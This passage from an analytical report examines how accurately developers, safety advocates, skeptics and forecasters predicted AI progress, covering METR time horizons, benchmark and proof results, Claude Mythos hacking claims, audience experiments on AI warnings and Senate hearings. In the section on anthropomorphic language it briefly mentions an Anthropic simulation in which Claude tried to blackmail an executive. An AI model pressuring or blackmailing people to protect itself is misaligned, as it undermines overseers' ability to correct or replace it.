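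Something similar happened in November 2026, after Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit behind the programmer trials, unusual access to its internal evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that AI progress at the company was running at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had led many people to expect self-improving AI sooner. The next day, forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their own dates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Two days after that, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, did the same in *Updates from METR report*.

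The three experts' alarmed posts all relied on the same report, so they were not three independent warnings. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so none of the three could check it. They may well all be right, but if METR misjudged, they are all wrong in the same direction.

METR's chart of AI progress has a similar position in the wider debate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that engineers and businesspeople post it endlessly and that Transformer regularly cites it too. The AI Futures forecasters once called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. By August 2026, they were listing its "huge weaknesses" and had added two other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines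 Update*). These methods make the forecasters less dependent on METR but more dependent on the companies.

Skeptics who rely on each other have the same problem. Ten columnists who all cite either Gary Marcus or the single trial in which AI slowed programmers down provide about as much independent evidence as one or two skeptics.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier prediction contests, to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared those answers with the forecasts.

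Both groups underestimated AI. They had forecast models' scores on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They had also forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
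|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

These four failures are closer to a single failure, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have gotten all four forecasts wrong.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The specialists were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the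 two groups were almost equally accurate. So specialists' optimism about their field is not a reliable guide to its progress.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which means individuals' errors were far from perfectly correlated. But even the median did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was also not measurably related to how much long-run danger people saw. Forecasting accuracy in the tournament therefore gives no reason to trust either those who fear extinction or those who dismiss it.

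Todd (2026) later reached a similar conclusion about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares forecasts with results from the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that it would have worked well to expect what they promised in six months to take six to 18. He has a stake in this, having argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, but he judges his own numbers to have been too low too.

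### Time horizons

METR's chart plots the "time horizons" of AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon does not necessarily work for five hours, and it still fails at some five-minute tasks.

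In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of just under an hour, and METR estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the best model in November 2026 would have had a horizon of six or seven hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

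Some safety advocates had expected this even sooner. In August 2025, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt revisited his reasons for expecting very fast progress that year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Such progress might have brought an eight-hour horizon by then, but it hadn't. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, in February 2026.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. METR then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours. As of November, her first guess looks more accurate than the revised one. This comparison is rough, because METR has since changed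 its tasks and Cotra had doubted that it could measure horizons as long as 100 hours. But the METR estimate that changed her mind was also very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

Outside analysts have found that the growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the calculation allowing for errors in the human completion times, some of which METR had to guess. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal steps on METR's chart are not equally hard. A 30-minute task is only slightly harder for models than a two-minute one, so going from 3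 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If so, the recent doublings represent more progress than the early ones.

Time horizons are harder to interpret for ordinary work. METR's long tasks have answers that a program can check, and companies can train models on such problems by automatically rewarding right answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures since 2024 but warned that this might not extend to work whose quality is hard to judge. METR has tested models on some work of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such tasks,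 but from a lower level.

Companies have begun to publish internal figures. OpenAI reported in November that its agents finished 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is close to the 50 percent success rate that METR uses, but on tasks roughly a tenth as long. The technology writer Ramez Naam used a stricter standard of 80 percent success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam calculated that an extension of METR's line implied a horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which was 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes that OpenAI's data showed.

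Some of this gap exists because the tasks differ. A researcher may give an agent a vague or impossible task, while METR picks tasks that a person can finish. Naam discusses that objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is well ahead. Still, an employer's work looks more like OpenAI's than like METR's, so the in-house figures are the better guide for anyone interested in jobs. Naam, who thinks the famous forecasts are wrong, also got most of his evidence from developers.

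In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had met it. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were failing at more than half of the tasks of two to four hours. The announcement can still be true, because the target concerned what the system can do, not how often it succeeds. The next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be much easier to judge if OpenAI specifies the required success rate in advance.

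### Puzzles and proofs

Some results do not rely on companies' own reports. The AI researcher François Chollet, a longtime critic of the idea that language models were close to general intelligence, designed the ARC-AGI tests as puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 had scored 3 percent on the second version. In November 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent.

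The third version gives models unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored below 1 percent. Eight months later, Astra scored 100 percent using software adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79. Reporting only the 100 percent score would exaggerate the result, but even the lower score means that models went from solving almost none of the test to solving most of it within a year.

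On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's maintainers certified the proof the next day, so accepting it does not require trusting Anthropic.

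In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three a day later because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Because the manuscripts were public, outsiders could also catch failures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. It also tests the common skeptical idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

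Few of the 2022 forecasters can have expected anything like this, since they thought an AI was unlikely to win a high school competition by 2025. But mathematics is the field where answers are easiest to check, so it is a poor sample of what people do at work.

### Named predictions

The website AI Forecast Ledger collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. As of September 4, 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five of its 11 forecasts as settled and only one of them, a forecast of an Olympiad gold medal, as a hit. The table includes those five, along with some by safety advocates and skeptics.

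| Who and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Missed the five years, and hospitals still need radiologists |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce | Programmers took up agents, but most companies saw no change in output |
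| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90 percent of code in three to six months | Missed the date, though AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers |
| Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2022 | Chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025: 8 percent (Christiano), at least 16 percent (Yudkowsky) | It happened |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | 27 hours in November |
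| Yann LeCun, 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots could soon explain this |
| Bryan Caplan, economist, January 2023 | No AI will earn A's on five of six of Caplan's exams before 2029 | GPT-4 earned an A on one of them in March 2023 |
| Gary Marcus, 2024 | Offered to bet Musk $1 million against Musk's forecast | Would have won |

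The ledger grades forecasts more strictly than their original wording justifies. It labels Hinton's forecast "Radiologists obsolete," but he predicted that software would do better than radiologists, and he allowed that it might take ten years. The ledger's summary of Altman's statement leaves out his word "may." Critics who quote executives also leave out such qualifications.

Developers and safety advocates mostly predicted the direction of progress correctly but got the dates wrong. The skeptics who were wrong had said that something would not happen for many years, or ever. Marcus did best by betting that something would not happen by a specific date. But widely publicized predictions are more extreme than ordinary ones, and these ten or so are not a random sample, so they can't show who forecasts better on average.

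Forecast dates can also move in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. He later moved his dates back, and at the start of 2026 his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved that date up to mid-2028. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, all of the team's forecasters expected an even more demanding milestone, AI that outdoes the best human researchers, during 2027. Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but most of these changes trace back to METR's measurements, so the team's forecasts and METR's charts are one line of evidence.

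### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case of safety advocates taking up a developer's claim, which others then checked, concerns hacking. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described a leap in its ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. The company withheld the model from the public and offered selected organizations up to $100 million in free use so that they could repair their software first.

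Others soon repeated the claim as fact. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stated that Mythos had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, without attributing this to Anthropic. Podcast host Rob Wiblin told his audience that the previous model could turn a Firefox bug into a serious attack 1 percent of the time, and that Mythos could do so 72 percent of the time.

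A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum looked up how Anthropic had tested this. The company had used an imitation of Firefox without some of its main defenses. Nearly all of the successes relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed, and the success rate fell to 4.4 percent when Anthropic removed them. Anthropic had published all of this, so readers of the original had a fair chance of understanding the number, but Wiblin's listeners did not. The writer also suspected that Anthropic was trying to build excitement before selling shares to the public. One person replied that the writer examined claims of progress more strictly than claims that progress had stalled.

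In June Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated the two skills that Anthropic had announced together. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index for exploiting known flaws and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of that trend.

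The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But these organizations had just received a great deal of free computing, and earlier models might have found as many flaws with the same amount. At curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Mozilla, however, rated it as good as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered.

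Several skeptics had also wrongly argued that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5. Some of the tests they relied on had used an early version of Mythos, which was about equal to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic sent to its partners was much stronger. On other benchmarks, both models scored too close to the maximum to show a difference. People who repeated the comparison to each other came to share the same error, much as those who repeated the 72 percent figure had.

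The UK's AI Security Institute, a government evaluator outside the industry, estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. The following February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Wiblin, replying to the critics in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, called himself "50/50" on the question. That seems about right for the announcement as a whole, though Epoch AI's split between finding flaws and exploiting them is more useful. Safety advocates who accepted Anthropic's claims were right about exploiting flaws, but they claimed more than the evidence supported about finding them. They should also have explained how the company had tested the model.

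### What people expect now

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups had similar ideas of what AI could already do but different expectations for the future.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
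| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own job by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less (people who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |

Staff may know better than the public because they use models that the public can't. But they also chose to work at a company founded on the expectation of very powerful AI, and they talk to each other regularly, so their errors may be correlated. If that correlation (ρ) were 0.6, the average of all 1,334 staff forecasts would be less accurate than the average of two independent ones. So far, people with their outlook have forecast more accurately, but mainly on questions about what models can do in tests.

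Among both the public and the developers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, by about the same amount in each group. So the two groups share a premise about how capability leads to job loss, even though they disagree about how capable AI will become. Employment records so far support this premise least. The researchers also put each person's answers into an economic model. The median answer from American adults implied that the economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030, about twice its usual rate, and the median answer from staff implied 17.1 percent. By comparison, the executives who expected AI to add 0.8 percent to output over three years look more skeptical than either group.

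Forecasting specialists gave later dates. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel when AI would beat top professionals, those at the 90th percentile, in every occupation that is mainly not physical. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming this happens by 2100. The standard is demanding, because a single occupation in which AI fell short would delay the date. But it is close to what Amodei meant by "better than humans at essentially everything," which he thought could be a few years away.

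The panel is more varied than a company's staff, so its members should be less likely to make the same mistakes. In an earlier round, described in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 57 of its 277 experts came from industry, and the rest were computer scientists, economists and think tank researchers. But the 2022 tournament's group was also mixed, and it badly underestimated AI. The panel answered before the autumn's proofs and METR's November reports, so it may give earlier dates in its next round.

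### Whether agreeing with developers helped

Critics who accepted developers' forecasts of how AI would perform on tests have so far been more accurate than critics who dismissed them. Forecasts about programming, mathematics and exploiting software flaws have largely come true, some of them a year late. Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025 was wrong. The evidence does not yet support claims that AI can do open-ended research with little supervision, though METR and OpenAI both report progress.

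Critics could forecast and check AI progress without relying on developers. An algorithm that extended existing trends did at least as well as the experts in the 2022 tournament, and ARC-AGI scores and computer-checked proofs are available to anyone. Shared assumptions made people less accurate when they repeated an executive's predicted date, or quoted a percentage without the conditions of the test, as with Mythos and Firefox. For a senator who wants to show that AI is becoming very capable, the Riemann proof is now better evidence than any of Amodei's predictions, though it isn't evidence of how many people will lose their jobs.

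## Experiments on what these claims do to audiences

Campaigners who repeat a developer's forecast hope to change what their listeners think or do. A few researchers have tested whether such claims do. They usually assign people at random to read a warning about AI and compare their answers with those of people who read something else or nothing.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Present-harm critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from damage AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

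Hoes and Gilardi took real news headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ only in subject. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophes, present harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

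The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their rating of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could be chance. Ratings of present harms should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from them.

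One result did fit the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and indistinguishable from zero. People in every group of that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

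The experiments are good evidence about individual opinion, but each participant saw only five headlines, once. Participants could also rate both present and long-term dangers highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Hoes qualified the finding, telling the University of Zurich that the long-term discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, likewise says the result leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

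Critics who still make the distraction argument are mostly talking about institutions. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence on smoking by calling for more research. In his view, AI companies avoid regulation by keeping the debate focused on future risks. Hoes and Gilardi's surveys can't refute this claim because it is about how companies influence regulation.

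The argument itself needs evidence, however. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps, one of which is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and examines whether each step is true. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed alarmed people.

### Emails to state legislators

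In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2024) worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, randomly sending each legislator one of six versions of the message. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams or the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others offered neutral facts about AI with a fact sheet, and a control version only introduced the think tank. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar, and Schiff and Schiff counted how many clicked on a link, registered or attended.

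Legislators who got a story were 30 percent more likely to respond than those who got a control email, and expert information did about as well as stories. Such an increase can be small in absolute terms. If 10 in every 100 legislators responded to the control email, 13 would have responded to a story. Legislators were as interested in AI's social harms as in its economic and geopolitical importance, regardless of party.

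A critic can therefore get a lawmaker's attention with a story like Williams's, which doesn't require believing that AI is powerful. But clicking on a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a bill, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT's release. It also didn't make legislators choose between subjects. A better test of distraction would have them read a warning about either extinction or hiring software, then let them attend only one of two briefings, one on each subject.

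### Why campaigners choose jobs

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues wanted to know which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. The researchers, from the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, are safety advocates who think AI could cause human extinction and want stronger rules to prevent it.

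An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's scales, this method makes people choose between dangers.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about extinction scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that extinction came last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are a small sample of a theme, and mental health scored below average only because people disliked one line about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality.

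The test measured which messages people preferred and did not require them to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw job loss as a political issue. They tended to think retraining was their own responsibility, which is discouraging for a campaign that wants them to call a senator.

The results still give safety advocates a motive to talk about job losses whether or not they expect them. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they hope anger about everyday harms will lead to independent audits and testing before release, which could also guard against catastrophe. They recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be," just after explaining that such stories make people overestimate how often the harm occurs. They also cite research on entry-level work, so they have some evidence for the jobs message, but a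 campaigner who followed only the scores would use that message even without the evidence.

The finding about extinction may already be out of date. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, posted a warning about AI that drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Viewing a post is not the same as signing a petition, but the message test would be worth repeating now.

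### Telling people that AI will take their jobs

People may pick a message as compelling because they already agree with it, so the best-scoring message might change very few minds. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether forecasts of job loss change minds, with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group got no forecast.

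According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), people who read any of the forecasts were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group. An earlier date did not generally make them more concerned, and it did not increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable.

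For campaigners, this is a reason not to exaggerate. Changing "by 2060" to "by 2026" risks being wrong within two years and, on this evidence, wins no extra support for the policies. But the experiment is old, and a forecast that sounded far-fetched in March 2024 may sound more plausible to people who have since watched an AI agent do part of their work.

### What Americans expect

In *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026), the Pew Research Center reports that 71 percent of the American adults it surveyed in June expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, while only 5 percent expected more jobs. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent, according to the center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026).

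Most Americans therefore accept a mild version of the job replacement claim. Pew's question does not distinguish someone who expects AI to eliminate 2 percent of jobs from someone who expects it to eliminate half. People are also less worried about their own jobs. In a Gallup poll reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier but still far below 71 percent.

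Americans expect AI to make the economy grow without adding jobs, according to an October poll of more than 7,300 adults described in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026). Many executives forecast nearly the same outcome, and Sanders warns about it.

The polls can't show who persuaded the public. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. ChatGPT and the open letter asking for a pause both came out in that period. The figure has hardly changed since and was 52 percent again in 2026, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The belief that AI will lead to job losses kept growing while general concern stayed level. Layoff announcements, experience with better models, and repeated forecasts from executives and opponents alike could all have contributed.

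Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, suggest that fear of AI may already be lowering Americans' confidence, even if AI is not yet taking their jobs. *AI Narrative Breakdown* argues that this fear also makes workers accept lower pay, but none of the experiments in this section measured this.

### Do warnings make AI seem more capable?

The charge of criti-hype depends on a testable prediction. If critics promote AI by warning about it, people who hear a warning should believe afterward that AI can do more than they had thought.

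Hoes and Gilardi's result for catastrophe may not support this, because they asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. People could give a higher answer because they thought the machines were cleverer or the companies were careless. They noticed that the question mixed different things, and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later experiments.

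Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, though they mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks," changes readers' views of it. The wording made little difference. To check that reading could change anyone's views, they also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet containing excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

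After reading, the Doomsday readers rated AI's effect on society 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale and had less faith in safety testing. But they did not clearly come to think that AI was more capable. Among those with an opinion, the share who expected AI to be at least as good as human doctors at managing treatment within 10 to 20 years fell from 35 to 31 percent. The corresponding share for human teachers rose by 4 percentage points. Neither change is distinguishable from chance.

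Hou and colleagues also combined six questions about AI replacing people into one score, which did not change. The data were about seven times more probable if the packet had no effect on this score than if it had one. Only one of the six questions showed a possible sign of criti-hype. The share who said AI would put human experts out of a job rose by about 9 points, but the group was too small for the result to be conclusive. So one sitting with frightening material made people more hostile to AI without making them much more impressed by it.

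Longer exposure to a persuasive speaker can have a larger effect on fear. In March 2026 Nate Soares, a coauthor of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience before and after the event. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out or permanently disempower humanity rose from about 50 to 57 percent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and the speaker and the host ran the survey. The questions covered only risk, so the results don't show whether listeners thought more highly of today's models.

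Nobody seems to have tested the central prediction of criti-hype directly. This is not surprising, since few studies of public attitudes to AI use experiments and hardly any deal with AGI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that only 12.4 percent used survey experiments.

A direct test would need four groups. One would read an executive's promise that AI will soon do most office work. Another would read a critic who accepts the promise and calls it a disaster, and a third would read a critic who argues, with examples, that the product does not work. The control group would read a neutral article about AI. Everyone would estimate things that researchers can check, such as how often current models finish a two-hour programming task and what the unemployment rate will be in a year. Researchers would ask again a month later to see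 whether any effect lasted. If the charge of criti-hype is right, people who read the alarmed critic should raise their estimates about as much as people who read the executive.

Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ d²

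people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose σ is one point on a five-point scale. A difference of 0.25 points, like the one Hoes and Gilardi found for catastrophe, would need about 250 people in each group. A difference of 0.1 would need nearly 1,570, or about 6,300 for all four groups, which is still fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

Their public data could give a partial answer sooner. In the second experiment, they also asked people how powerful they thought AI was, so a researcher could compare the answers of people who read about extinction with those of people who read about AI's benefits.

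Questions with checkable answers matter because raising readers' estimates can make those estimates more accurate. Todd found that the public had underestimated recent progress in AI, so an alarming article might give readers a more accurate view of what models can do but a less accurate view of unemployment, which has stayed low.

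## The claims in hearings, bills and regulation

Lawmakers leave a better record than newspaper readers do, because transcripts preserve what witnesses told them and bills show what they did about it.

### Six Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted about 15 hours of testimony into themes, a few lines at a time, looking for beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up. Three beliefs recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it because their products carry American values. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism."

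Leach's best example of a lost qualification concerns medicine. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help with problems such as climate change and cancer, but added that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses." The example of Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, is weaker because he kept the conditions, speaking of AI's "potential" and of what drug companies "could" do.

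The order of events also suggests that some senators arrived with these beliefs rather than learning them from the witnesses. Cory Booker spoke of the genie and its bottle at the first hearing, before William Dally of Nvidia did at the third. Chris Coons worried at the first hearing that China was building its political system into AI, before Rijul Gupta, who ran the startup Deep Media, warned against copying Chinese regulation at the fifth.

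Leach's abstract describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and the results section puts industry at ten of 16. But the methods section and the appendix both give 21 witnesses. By the appendix's labels, eight of the 21 came purely from the technology industry, and three of those eight ran startups and testified about election deepfakes. Five more had some past or present tie to the industry: Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and William Saunders. All five are better known for criticizing AI companies than for speaking for them. Including them brings the total to 13, or 62 percent, almost the same share as ten of 16.

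Leach's conclusion also rests on a premise about the technology. It calls AI's promised capabilities unproven and endorses Emily Bender's view that the products will never live up to the hype. This position was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now, when anyone can check an AI's proof of a famous conjecture. AI's ability to cure cancer is still unproven. Blumenthal's guess that "superhuman AI" might be a couple of years away was too early, though not by much in mathematics. The word "misunderstandings" fits his remark about cancer better than it fits the general expectation that AI would soon be far more capable.

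Blumenthal evidently thought he could regulate a technology he didn't expect anyone to pause, although Leach says that believing in inevitability kept him from considering rules that would slow AI or limit the power of its makers. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," but he was comparing AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers, and he seemed to want more enforcement. Less than two months later, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies building the most advanced models should need a license from an independent body. Hawley, with Blumenthal's support, later introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would create a federal program in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. Neither proposal has become law.

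### How a premise shapes a rule

A shared assumption can determine much of a law's content before anyone drafts it. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who examined more than 15 Senate Commerce Committee hearings held between 2015 and 2020. At every one, technology executives described privacy as a matter of individual choice and control. Under that definition, a company protects privacy by showing people a consent form, however much data it then collects. Critics who ask only for clearer consent forms have accepted the same definition.

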